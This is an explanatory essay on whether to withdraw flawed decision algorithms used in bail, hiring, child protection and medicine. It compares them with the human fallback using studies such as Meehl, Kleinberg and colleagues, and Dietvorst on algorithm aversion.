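# Judging a flawed AI system against the human process it would replace

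## What is an AI system compared with when someone proposes to switch it off?

Banks, courts, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, bail, an interview, a scan or a place to live. An algorithm here means any explicit rule or statistical model that turns information about a case into a prediction or a decision. Algorithms range from points scores that a clerk could add up by hand to large language models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of Americans lived in places where courts used risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

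These systems make mistakes, which often harm some groups more than others. When a journalist or an auditor reveals this, people usually propose switching the system off. But someone still has to make decisions about the applicants, defendants and patients. Whether those people are better off depends on who decides and how well.

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, such as a defendant marked as high risk who would not have committed a crime, or an applicant screened out who could have done the job. A false negative is a case wrongly passed, such as a defendant marked as low risk who goes on to commit a crime. A disparity is a difference between groups in error rates or in outcomes such as jail and loans. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice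 as high for Black defendants as for white ones (Narayanan, 2025, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*).

An organisation that learns of such a problem can withdraw the system (stop using it). If people then make the decisions again, the withdrawal is a reversion. The organisation can instead keep the system in service and attempt a repair by changing the system's data, target or threshold, or the way staff use it.

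### Four comparators

Arguments about withdrawal tend to slide between four different standards, often within a single article.

One comparison is with a process that makes no errors. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether anyone was wronged, since a person whom a model wrongly rejects has a complaint however badly a human would have done. It doesn't help in choosing what to do next, because nobody can supply such a process. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, describes teaching a class about a model that predicted which students would drop out of college and was right about 85% of the time. The students debated whether to trust something so imperfect. Logg asked them how well a person would predict the same thing, and whether a person would even reach 60%. That was the right question, but the 60% was only a guess, which makes it a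 poor comparison for the model's measured accuracy.

Another standard is the human process as it was before the system arrived. This process at least existed, and it may have left records. An analyst can try to use them to work out a human baseline, which is how well people do the same task on the same kinds of case, measured in the same way as the system, but this is harder than it sounds. The old process may also no longer be available, because staff leave, caseloads grow and laws change. Liu and colleagues point out that courts often adopted risk scores alongside bail reform, so comparing results from before and after the algorithm also means comparing results from before and after the reform.

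If an AI system were switched off today, the relevant comparison would be with the fallback process, meaning whatever would make the decisions instead, with the staff, time and rules it would then have. That process may not involve a professional thinking carefully about each case. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), studied American waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding. Most of the agencies they describe do not give front-line staff full discretion. Officials pick the attributes that should earn priority, divide continuous measures such as income into categories, and then choose by hand which categories go first. In housing, the resulting priorities mixed local ties, health needs and old ideas about the "deserving poor". *A Baseline that Matters* therefore proposes these category rules as the benchmark for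 algorithms in social policy.

The fallback can also be cruder than that. Many American cities used a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, to rank homeless people for scarce housing until evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups and OrgCode, the firm behind it, announced that cities should phase it out. Liu and colleagues list alternatives for the same housing that include first-come-first-served allocation, luck, and caseworkers' discretion, which may be uneven.

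The last comparison is with a repaired version of the system. Logg describes three ways to repair one: collect better data, which may mean changing how people decide in the first place; keep the old data but add a rule, such as one that accounts for diversity; or replace the inputs that carry the bias. Logg criticizes companies for skipping these repairs after a public outcry and going back to their earlier, faulty process.

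### An invented example

Suppose an employer screens 5,000 applicants from group A and 5,000 from group B, with the same number of suitable people in each group. Suppose also that each process accepts the same number of unsuitable applicants. The figures below are the numbers of suitable applicants each process rejects.

| Who screens | Wrongly rejected, group A | Wrongly rejected, group B | Both groups | Gap between groups |
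|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it stands | 300 | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| People | 550 | 650 | 1,200 | 100 |
| The repaired model | 350 | 400 | 750 | 50 |

An auditor who looks only at the model's row finds that it wrongly rejects twice as many people from group B as from group A, which is a serious disparity. Compared with an error-free process, the model wrongly decides 900 cases and the human screeners 1,200. The repaired model would also make errors, so every option fails this standard and the auditor can't use it to choose between them.

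Replacing the model with people shrinks the gap between the groups from 300 to 100, so an employer that cares only about the gap should switch the model off. But the gap shrinks because people wrongly reject 250 more applicants from group A and 50 more from group B. In aggregate, group B gains no interviews, and the change harms A a lot and B a little. It can be defended on the grounds that, if the two groups compete for the same few jobs, group B's relative position matters as well as its own error count. Still, anyone who defends it should say openly that 300 more suitable people lose out.

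The margin for group B is small, however. Fifty errors in 5,000 applicants is one percentage point, and the figure of 650 comes from whichever screeners the employer measured. Group B would do better after a withdrawal if the screeners who took over made 590 errors in that group, and much worse if they were new to the work and made 800. The conclusion for group B, which prompted the complaint, therefore depends on how many errors the replacement screeners would make, which is the number an employer is least likely to have.

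The repaired model changes the verdict again. In both groups, it makes fewer errors than people do, and it has the smallest gap of all, so both keeping the old model and going back to people look like poor choices. However, group A suffers 50 more wrongful rejections than under the original model, while group B suffers 200 fewer. Repairs also take time and sometimes fail. In the months until the new version works, the employer must still use either the flawed model or the fallback.

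### Most systems advise people

The table also simplifies by assuming that the model decides alone. When the stakes are high, people usually make the final decision, and the algorithm gives them a score or a recommendation. Switching it off then removes that advice, so the relevant comparison is between people with the tool and people without it.

It is not always clear whether a system makes decisions itself or advises a person who does. Narayanan describes vendors who sell a tool on the promise of full automation and, when errors come to light, point to fine print that requires a human to always decide. An audit of the model's scores measures how the model would do by itself, but not how a judge or caseworker does after reading those scores.

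*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone by giving the decision-maker the AI's recommendation in a random subset of cases. In its bail trial, the risk score did not improve judges' accuracy. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment on child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Staff who had the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income than staff without it, and smaller disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone, though some of these estimates are imprecise. The experiment tested only the first two arrangements, so the algorithm-only results are estimates. On its own, the algorithm would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than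 the unaided staff did. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would have had good grounds to call for its withdrawal, but withdrawing it would have made the disparities larger.

An AI tool's advice can also have no effect. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that randomised which caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions for jobseekers, and those who could see the suggestions largely ignored them. Withdrawing such a tool removes little harm or benefit, whatever its error rates.

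### Where the question came from

Researchers were comparing formulas with experts long before anyone worried about biased AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compares this count with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count, but their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. The psychiatrists also left out an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

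The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies, or as few as 16 by a stricter standard, in a 1954 book. By his count, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one, and he later concluded that the exception was a tie. He cautioned that nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis, and that they often included little information about the clinicians' skill.

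Forty years later, Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarised a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. The studies covered medical diagnosis, parole, bankruptcy, job success and much else. To be included, a study had to have both methods predict for the same individuals, so that neither got easier cases. The clinician could have more information than the formula but never less, and in most of the studies had more. Grove and Meehl treated a difference as decisive if it was about as large as 60% right against 50%. The formula did decisively better in 64 studies, the two were roughly even in 64, and the clinician did decisively better in 8, which had nothing obvious in common.

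*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the average advantage of formulas over clinicians at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The advantage is consistent but modest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, says that in the median study formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. At those rates, formulas would give 500 more correct answers than clinicians over 10,000 cases, but would still get 2,700 wrong.

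The studies show that human judgment is a weak default, which is a good reason to ask for the human error rate before switching off a modern system and reverting to people. They do not settle the decision, because they compared predictions and not organisations. They do not establish what happens when an office installs a formula and overworked staff have to use it. One study in Meehl's book came close to testing this. In it, 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen, and those who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the weaker counsellors caught up with the better ones once they could use it. The meta-analysis measured overall accuracy but not fairness, and a formula can be more accurate overall while doing worse for a minority. It also did not cover appeals, where a person points out that the file is wrong and someone corrects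 it.

Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favour because a formula is generally cheaper than a clinician. That is plausible for a two-variable equation, but a large system may not be cheaper, because an organisation has to buy, check and maintain it. Liu and colleagues want its cost weighed against the alternatives.

### The argument since 2018

The current dispute owes a lot to a short article in the *Harvard Business Review*, *Want Less-Biased Decisions?* (Miller, 2018), which complained that critics of algorithms "rarely ask how well the systems they analyze would operate without algorithms". Miller cited five studies, on mortgages, job screening, bail, child protection and the choice of company directors, and concluded that algorithms were less biased and more accurate than the people they replaced. He accepted that an organisation should keep its existing process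 if an algorithm proved more biased. But two of the five studies, those on bail and directors, got their results by running a model over past records, so they compare an algorithm that nobody was using with the human process as it used to be.

Critics objected to the comparison itself. They said they already knew how biased people are, and that some of them had studied it for years. Miller had acknowledged the worry that algorithms are opaque and unaccountable, but had then discussed only bias. Organisations often run an algorithm at a scale no human decision-maker reaches, and often without any way to appeal. Staff who are officially allowed to overrule it may not feel able to. The critics also saw no reason to choose the less terrible of two existing processes when one could build a better one that combines people and machines.

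Miller's "rarely" was probably too strong. *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, argues that any evaluation of fairness must include a counterfactual analysis of how an algorithm's design and use affect people's well-being. More recently, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses "the option not to use AI" and cites Miller's article for the case against that option.

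Another objection does not depend on error rates. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, based on a forecast that defendants could hardly challenge. Much the same objection applies to a judge who detains people on a hunch about their future, so going back to judges would not resolve it.

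## How can the human process be measured fairly?

The employer in the invented example knew how many suitable applicants its screeners had rejected. Real employers, courts and hospitals seldom know how often their own staff make such mistakes, and finding out is harder than auditing a model. An analyst can rerun a model on every past case, change one detail in a file to see whether the score changes, or try another threshold, but nobody can do that with a judge. Judges mostly record their decisions without the probabilities they had in mind. ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS partly because the courts had a written score for each defendant.

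Researchers occasionally have people write down their predictions too. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in Essex County, New Jersey, in which judges recorded in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. The correlation between those predictions and what the defendants had done 20 years later was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This kind of study provides direct evidence about human judgment, but few organisations can wait 20 years for the results.

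### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge handles 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails the other 30 until trial. Of the 70, 7 fail to appear in court. Those 7 are the judge's false negatives. The false positives are the people among the 30 who would have appeared, but no record shows how many there were, because all 30 were in jail. The judge's total could be anywhere from 7 mistakes, if none of the 30 would have appeared, to 37, if all of them would have.

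In the selective labels problem, the decisions under study determine whose outcomes anyone sees. Banks don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, and employers don't learn how the people they turned down would have worked. The problem also affects the model's score. Suppose a judge releases 70 people and a model would also release 70, but 15 of the model's 70 are people the judge jailed. There is no record of how those 15 would have behaved if released.

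The lack of outcomes for people whom judges did not release can also affect measures of fairness. New York City's later release assessment came out of an analysis of over 1.6 million cases. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design organisation that worked on the project, the team compared false positive rates across racial and ethnic groups, counting people whom the tool classed as high risk but who returned for all their court dates. Court records can supply that count directly only for people whom judges released.

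The obvious fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age, with the same charge and record. This assumption can be wrong because judges see things that aren't in the file, such as relatives who have come to court or a defendant who is visibly drunk. If judges use this information well, the people they jail are riskier than their files suggest, and the analyst will overestimate how many the model could safely release. If judges are reacting to irrelevant details, the assumption causes less error. The analyst can't tell which is happening from the files alone.

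### Comparing judge and model at the same release rate

A simple comparison of failure rates favours strict judges. A judge who releases only the 40 safest-looking defendants will see fewer failures than one who releases 90, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Analysts therefore set the model's threshold to release the same share of defendants as the judge, then compare the failures. Any remaining difference should reflect skill rather than leniency.

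The missing outcomes are still a problem, but many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which lets an analyst compare judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a more lenient judge in the same courthouse gets a similar mix of defendants and releases 90 of 100, of whom 13 fail to appear. The analyst takes those 90, whose outcomes the court recorded, and removes the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest, leaving 70, as many as the strict judge released. If only 4 of those 70 failed to appear, compared with 7 of the strict judge's, the model chose better among comparable people, and the analyst didn't have to guess any outcomes.

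The analyst can use the model only to jail more people than the lenient judge did, because the analyst can't find out what the 10 people that judge jailed would have done if released. The model also benefits from whatever the lenient judge noticed about those 10, since they are already out of the pool. The test therefore compares a lenient judge plus a model against a strict judge alone.

### Estimating what the jailed defendants would have done

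With several judges, an analyst can go further. Add a third judge, who releases 80 people, of whom 10 fail to appear.

| Judge | Released out of 100 | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 7 |
| Middling | 80 | 10 |
| Lenient | 90 | 13 |
| Imaginary judge who releases everyone | 100 | 16 (estimated) |

Every 10 extra releases bring 3 more failures to appear, so extending the line suggests that 16 of every 100 defendants would miss court if judges released everyone. The strict judge released 7 of those 16 and must have jailed the other 9. The other 21 people the judge jailed would have come to court. The judge therefore made about 28 mistakes, most of them wrongful detentions.

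Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used near-random assignment to estimate the average risk of misconduct separately for Black and white defendants in New York. They concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions, meaning it remained between Black and white defendants who posed the same risk.

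The estimate is weakest in the last row of the table, because the people whom even the lenient judge jails may be much riskier than the rest. If 8 of those 10 people would have failed to appear, rather than 3, the total rises to 21, and the number of people the strict judge wrongly jailed falls from 21 to 16. The estimate is more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone. The assignment of defendants to judges also has to be close to random in practice. If the strict judge works nights and sees different kinds of arrest, the analyst will mistake a difference between defendants for a difference between judges.

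### One yardstick for disparities

Complaints about algorithms are often about disparities, which need to be measured the same way for people and machines. The usual test for people is a regression that compares how they treat each racial group after adjusting for every recorded reason for the decision. This test will typically find no direct effect of race in a model that never receives race as an input. That result is correct, but the model may still harm one group without good reason.

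In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) compare how groups are treated after adjusting only for risk. They studied New York police, who stopped 2.2 million pedestrians between 2008 and 2011 and frisked some of them for weapons, finding one in about 1.7% of frisks. The researchers used roughly the first million stops to model the risk that someone was carrying a weapon, then applied the model to the later stops. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage points more often than white pedestrians with the same estimated risk. The usual regression put the gap at only 3 to 4 points because it also adjusted for factors such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which predicted weapons poorly. An auditor who adjusts for officers' stated reasons will make the human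 process look fairer than it is.

Selective labels are a problem here too, since the police only found weapons on people they frisked. Jung and colleagues therefore tested how wrong their risk estimates would have to be to overturn the result. Large gaps remained even when the true risks differed from the estimates by an average of half the 1.7% base rate. To judge whether errors could be that large, they deleted 20 important items from the officers' forms and estimated the risks again. The estimates moved by 44% of the base rate, so the result holds despite a fairly severe loss of information. The same check would suit most claims that a model outperforms people, or the reverse.

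### Randomising who sees the tool

When people make the final decision, an organisation can show them the tool's advice in a random half of cases, as in the bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, which avoids part of the selective labels problem.

Suppose that without the tool, judges jail 30 of 100 defendants, and 7 of those released fail to appear. With the tool, they jail 25 of 100, and 8 of those released fail to appear. Let *F* be the number in each 100 who would fail to appear if released, which is unknown but should be the same in both groups. Without the tool, judges correctly jail *F* − 7 people and wrongly jail 30 − (*F* − 7), or 37 − *F*. With the tool, they wrongly jail 25 − (*F* − 8), or 33 − *F*. The difference is 4 whatever *F* is, so the tool prevents 4 wrongful detentions but adds 1 wrongful release. A court still has to decide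 whether that is a good trade, but it doesn't need to know how many mistakes its judges make in total.

The judges in such a trial don't quite represent the fallback process, however, because they see the tool in half their cases and may carry what they learn from it into the other half. They also haven't gone months without it.

The tool may change judges' incentives as well as what they know. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant is later arrested for something violent. If so, a court that switches the tool off also removes that protection, and judges may become harsher even if they had learned nothing from the score.

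### The same cases for everyone

Another approach is to give people and the model the same files and see who does better. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial product, predicts no more accurately than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

Test conditions can easily make people perform worse than they do at work. A judge who normally sees the defendant may get a one-page summary, and a doctor may have to work without colleagues or reference books. The summary often contains exactly the facts the model uses, so the test removes the extra information that might have justified keeping a person in the job. Test conditions can also make people perform better than they do at work. Volunteers who know someone is scoring them may concentrate harder than a caseworker at the end of a long day. If the test cases come from past decisions with known outcomes,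 they cover only the people whom someone chose to release, hire or treat.

A noise audit uses shared cases to measure noise, which is variation between decisions on like cases, whether between people or within one person over time. An organisation gives several staff the same files, has them decide independently and compares their decisions. It can also give each person the same file again weeks later, unannounced, to see how much their decision changes.

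Suppose five officers estimate one defendant's risk at 5%, 10%, 25%, 30% and 40%, and the true risk is 20%. Their average is 22%, so the group has little bias, but most of the individual estimates are far off. For numerical predictions, the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. Here that is 4 + 166 = 170, so almost all the error is noise. An auditor could calculate the variance without knowing the true risk, so a noise audit doesn't depend on outcomes that nobody sees.

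Court records suggest that judges' decisions are inconsistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research finding that judges in Louisiana hand down sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly loses, and that the effect is larger among judges who went there. They also describe a pattern in which one judge is lenient on one type of case and harsh on another, while a colleague does the opposite. The two could have identical release rates, so comparing averages would miss their disagreement.

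But a noise audit doesn't measure accuracy. A fixed formula gives the same answer every time, so it would pass perfectly even if every answer were wrong. Some disagreement between people may also reflect different views about how much risk is acceptable. An organisation could reduce noise by averaging several independent human estimates. In the example, averaging gives 22%, much better than most of the officers managed alone, though paying five people to read each file may cost too much.

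### New York bail as a full example

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), one of the best-known comparisons of people and algorithms, combined several of these methods. It used the records of roughly 750,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Its model predicted misconduct from facts such as the charge and the defendant's record and age, using a series of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

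New York suited the method because its judges differed widely in how often they released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan put the gap in release rates between the most and least lenient fifths of judges at nearly 25 percentage points. The researchers could therefore use the model to choose additional defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, and compare the results with those of stricter judges.

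The best-known numbers come from a further simulation, in which the model reranks all defendants. If the city jailed as many people as before but let the model choose them, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. If it instead kept crime at the existing level, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. It couldn't achieve both reductions in full. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, but violent crime and every other category also fell in the simulation. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

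The comparison between strict and lenient judges is fairly solid because it rests on outcomes that the courts recorded. The headline figures are less certain. They assume the model would release some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, using released defendants who looked similar in the data. They tested this in several ways and still found large gains, but the gains depend on outcomes that nobody observed.

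A fair measure also has to consider what judges were trying to do. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have had a goal that the model wasn't given. Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and racial inequity for this reason. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) lets judges' preferences vary between types of case and looks for mistakes that such preferences can't explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that, in related work, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This claim is much weaker than "the algorithm beats judges" and easier to defend. Because the estimate is a minimum, it doesn't show that the other 80% predict well.

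Finally, the simulation assumes that courts do what the model recommends, but when New York did give judges recommendations, they often didn't follow them. New York Focus' *Death at Rikers* (2021) describes a period in which judges usually ignored recommendations to release people accused of violent felonies, letting only 26% go without conditions. The law has also changed since the period studied. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Putting Bail Reform into Practice* reports that since 2020, judges have been unable to set bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. Judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 are therefore a well-measured human baseline, but they no longer represent the process New York would use without the model.

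### Why averages mislead

Most of these studies compare a model with people in general. But a defendant or patient gets one particular judge or doctor, and individual judges and doctors can differ greatly. For example, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better.

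Averaging people's results can even make them look worse than a model when each of them is just as good. Imagine a diagnostic model that catches 40% of bad outcomes if doctors tolerate false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, 68% if they tolerate 30%, and 80% if they tolerate 50%. One cautious doctor matches the model at the 10% setting, and another who flags patients freely matches it at the 50% setting. On average, the two doctors catch 60% of bad outcomes with a 30% false alarm rate, which is 8 points worse than the model at the same rate. But the doctors are as good as the model and disagree only about how many false alarms are worth accepting. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens whenever equally skilled people choose different trade-offs, because each further increase in false alarms catches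 fewer additional bad outcomes.

Feng and colleagues therefore assess doctors one at a time. Their data come from free check-ups for couples in China planning a pregnancy. Doctors classed each couple as risky or normal, and the records later showed whether the birth was normal. About 5% were not. Overall accuracy is useless here because classing every couple as normal would be right nearly 95% of the time, while the doctors were right 74% of the time. The doctors caught 28% of the abnormal births and wrongly flagged 24% of the normal ones. That is a poor result, since flagging 24% of couples at random would catch about 24% of the abnormal births.

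The model's accuracy was also modest. Given one abnormal and one normal birth, it would rank the abnormal one as riskier about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To find out which doctors it could beat, the researchers estimated both error rates, with a margin of uncertainty, for each of the 584 doctors with more than 300 patients. They replaced a doctor only if a single setting of the model did better on both error rates across the whole 95% confidence region. This strict rule replaced 175 doctors, or 30%. A less conservative Bayesian method, which uses the probability that the model is better, replaced 46.1%.

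They then tested the combination of the model and the remaining doctors on cases they had set aside. With the Bayesian method, the combination caught 46.6% more abnormal births than the doctors alone and wrongly flagged 10.1% fewer normal ones. The method replaced 51.2% of the doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. A hospital thinking of dropping such a model would want to know which of these doctors would take over.

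The method behind these results assumes that each doctor applies the same trade-off to all patients, so a doctor who deliberately warns more readily when a bad outcome would be especially serious may look unskilled. A doctor's correct warning to a couple also counts as a false alarm if treatment then prevents the problem. And some of the doctors who kept their jobs in the simulation had too few cases for anyone to tell whether they were better than the model.

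Feng and colleagues start with doctors in charge and put the burden of proof on the model. If the model were already in service, a hospital could reverse that burden and bring back only the doctors who demonstrably beat it. For doctors not shown to be either better or worse than the model, the decision to withdraw it would depend on which option the hospital treated as the default.

### Handing over some cases

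An organisation can also divide cases between AI and people. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study systems in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. The first component tries again until an answer passes or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. The organisation has to choose the passing score and that maximum. Answers that pass go out without human review, and people handle the rest.

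A high score doesn't guarantee a good answer, so Cho and Sun have human experts check a sample of the answers that each rule, a combination of passing score and number of attempts, would release. They then test whether the experts found few enough errors to conclude that the rule's true error rate is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, for instance, experts would have to check 59 answers released by a single rule and find no errors before the organisation could be 95% confident. When many rules are tested, one could pass by luck, so the method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence. The organisation then picks the approved rule that automates the most work.

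Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit. As the experts checked more answers, the share of questions the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.17% on average, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions. The guarantee is useful, but people still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions.

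The method also requires that new questions resemble those in the pilot and that the AI components stay fixed, so an organisation that upgrades its model has to start checking again. The experts define what counts as an error, but the method doesn't measure how often they would get the same questions wrong themselves. A firm could therefore hold its AI to a 5% limit that its own staff exceed.

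## Do people give up on algorithms too quickly after seeing them err?

A firm that tolerates errors from its staff but not from its AI may be showing algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. If this is common, organisations may withdraw some systems because people mind a machine's mistakes more than a person's, even when the fallback process is worse. Experiments find this pattern, but less widely than people often claim, and some apparent aversion is reasonable.

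### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' data, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same data.

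The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and the control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

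Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on themselves.

In two other experiments, participants predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. People made 90 to 97% more error than the model on this task, compared with 15 to 29% more when forecasting students' success, but in both tasks seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. The effect persisted, so pride in one's own judgment doesn't fully explain it, although more people chose the model over a stranger than over themselves.

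Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even people who saw the model do better were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that could test it, but not in the smaller airline experiment.

Seeing the model perform reduced confidence in it in all four of those experiments, while seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human in only one. Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles of the truth, and their estimates suggest that the loss of confidence in the model was not a mistake.

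| Forecasts within 5 percentiles | Model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who skipped the practice | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who saw both perform | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate, worked out from the bonuses | 18% | 14% |

People began with far too high an opinion of both the model and themselves, so those who lowered their opinion of the model were mostly correcting an overestimate. They should have lowered their opinion of themselves more than they did. The average participant who had seen both forecast still thought the model was more accurate, but most of them bet on themselves. Beliefs were less accurate in the larger airline experiment, where people who had seen both estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks, when it was about 4.4. But they estimated their own at 8.3, so they too should have chosen the model.

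The most damaging mistake was therefore in choosing between the model and the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. An organisation that chose the same way would stop using any model that only matched its staff. That could happen often, since formulas and clinicians performed about equally well in nearly half the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed.

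### Letting people adjust the forecast

Participants in these experiments had to use the model for every forecast or for none. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people make limited changes to the model's forecasts. They asked 288 participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

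People who could adjust each forecast moved it by less than 5 percentiles on average. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people used the model. People who could make adjustments also stayed more confident in the model after it erred. Groups with some control made more accurate forecasts overall because more of their members relied on the model.

This suggests that much of the aversion is a dislike of being unable to intervene. Instead of withdrawing the system, an organisation could let staff change its recommendations. But results suffer when people override badly, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. In the follow-up experiments, people performed better over time when they could adjust forecasts only by a limited amount than when they could change them freely.

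### Attitudes before any error

In the 2015 experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model perform were often happy to use it, so the results don't show that people distrust algorithms in general, although many writers cite them as proof of this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied people who hadn't seen the algorithm perform in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through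 a society for the study of decision-making, to predict the results on attraction, and the researchers expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record. 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. Both sets of results can be true because people often start out favouring an algorithm, then lose that preference when they see it make mistakes.

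The 2019 experiments also compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. When an organisation withdraws a system, experienced staff often take over its work, so their opinion of the system may be a poor guide to its value.

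Surveys also find that the preference for humans is fairly weak. Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, asked over 4,000 Americans whether a person or an algorithm should decide matters such as their application for a bank loan or their liability for a traffic offence. When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose a person. Many switched once they learned that the algorithm was faster, cheaper or more accurate. People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the survey first assigned them. This tendency could help keep an existing system in use, but it could also make people slow to restore one that has been withdrawn. The survey left out criminal sentencing, where people may object more strongly to algorithms.

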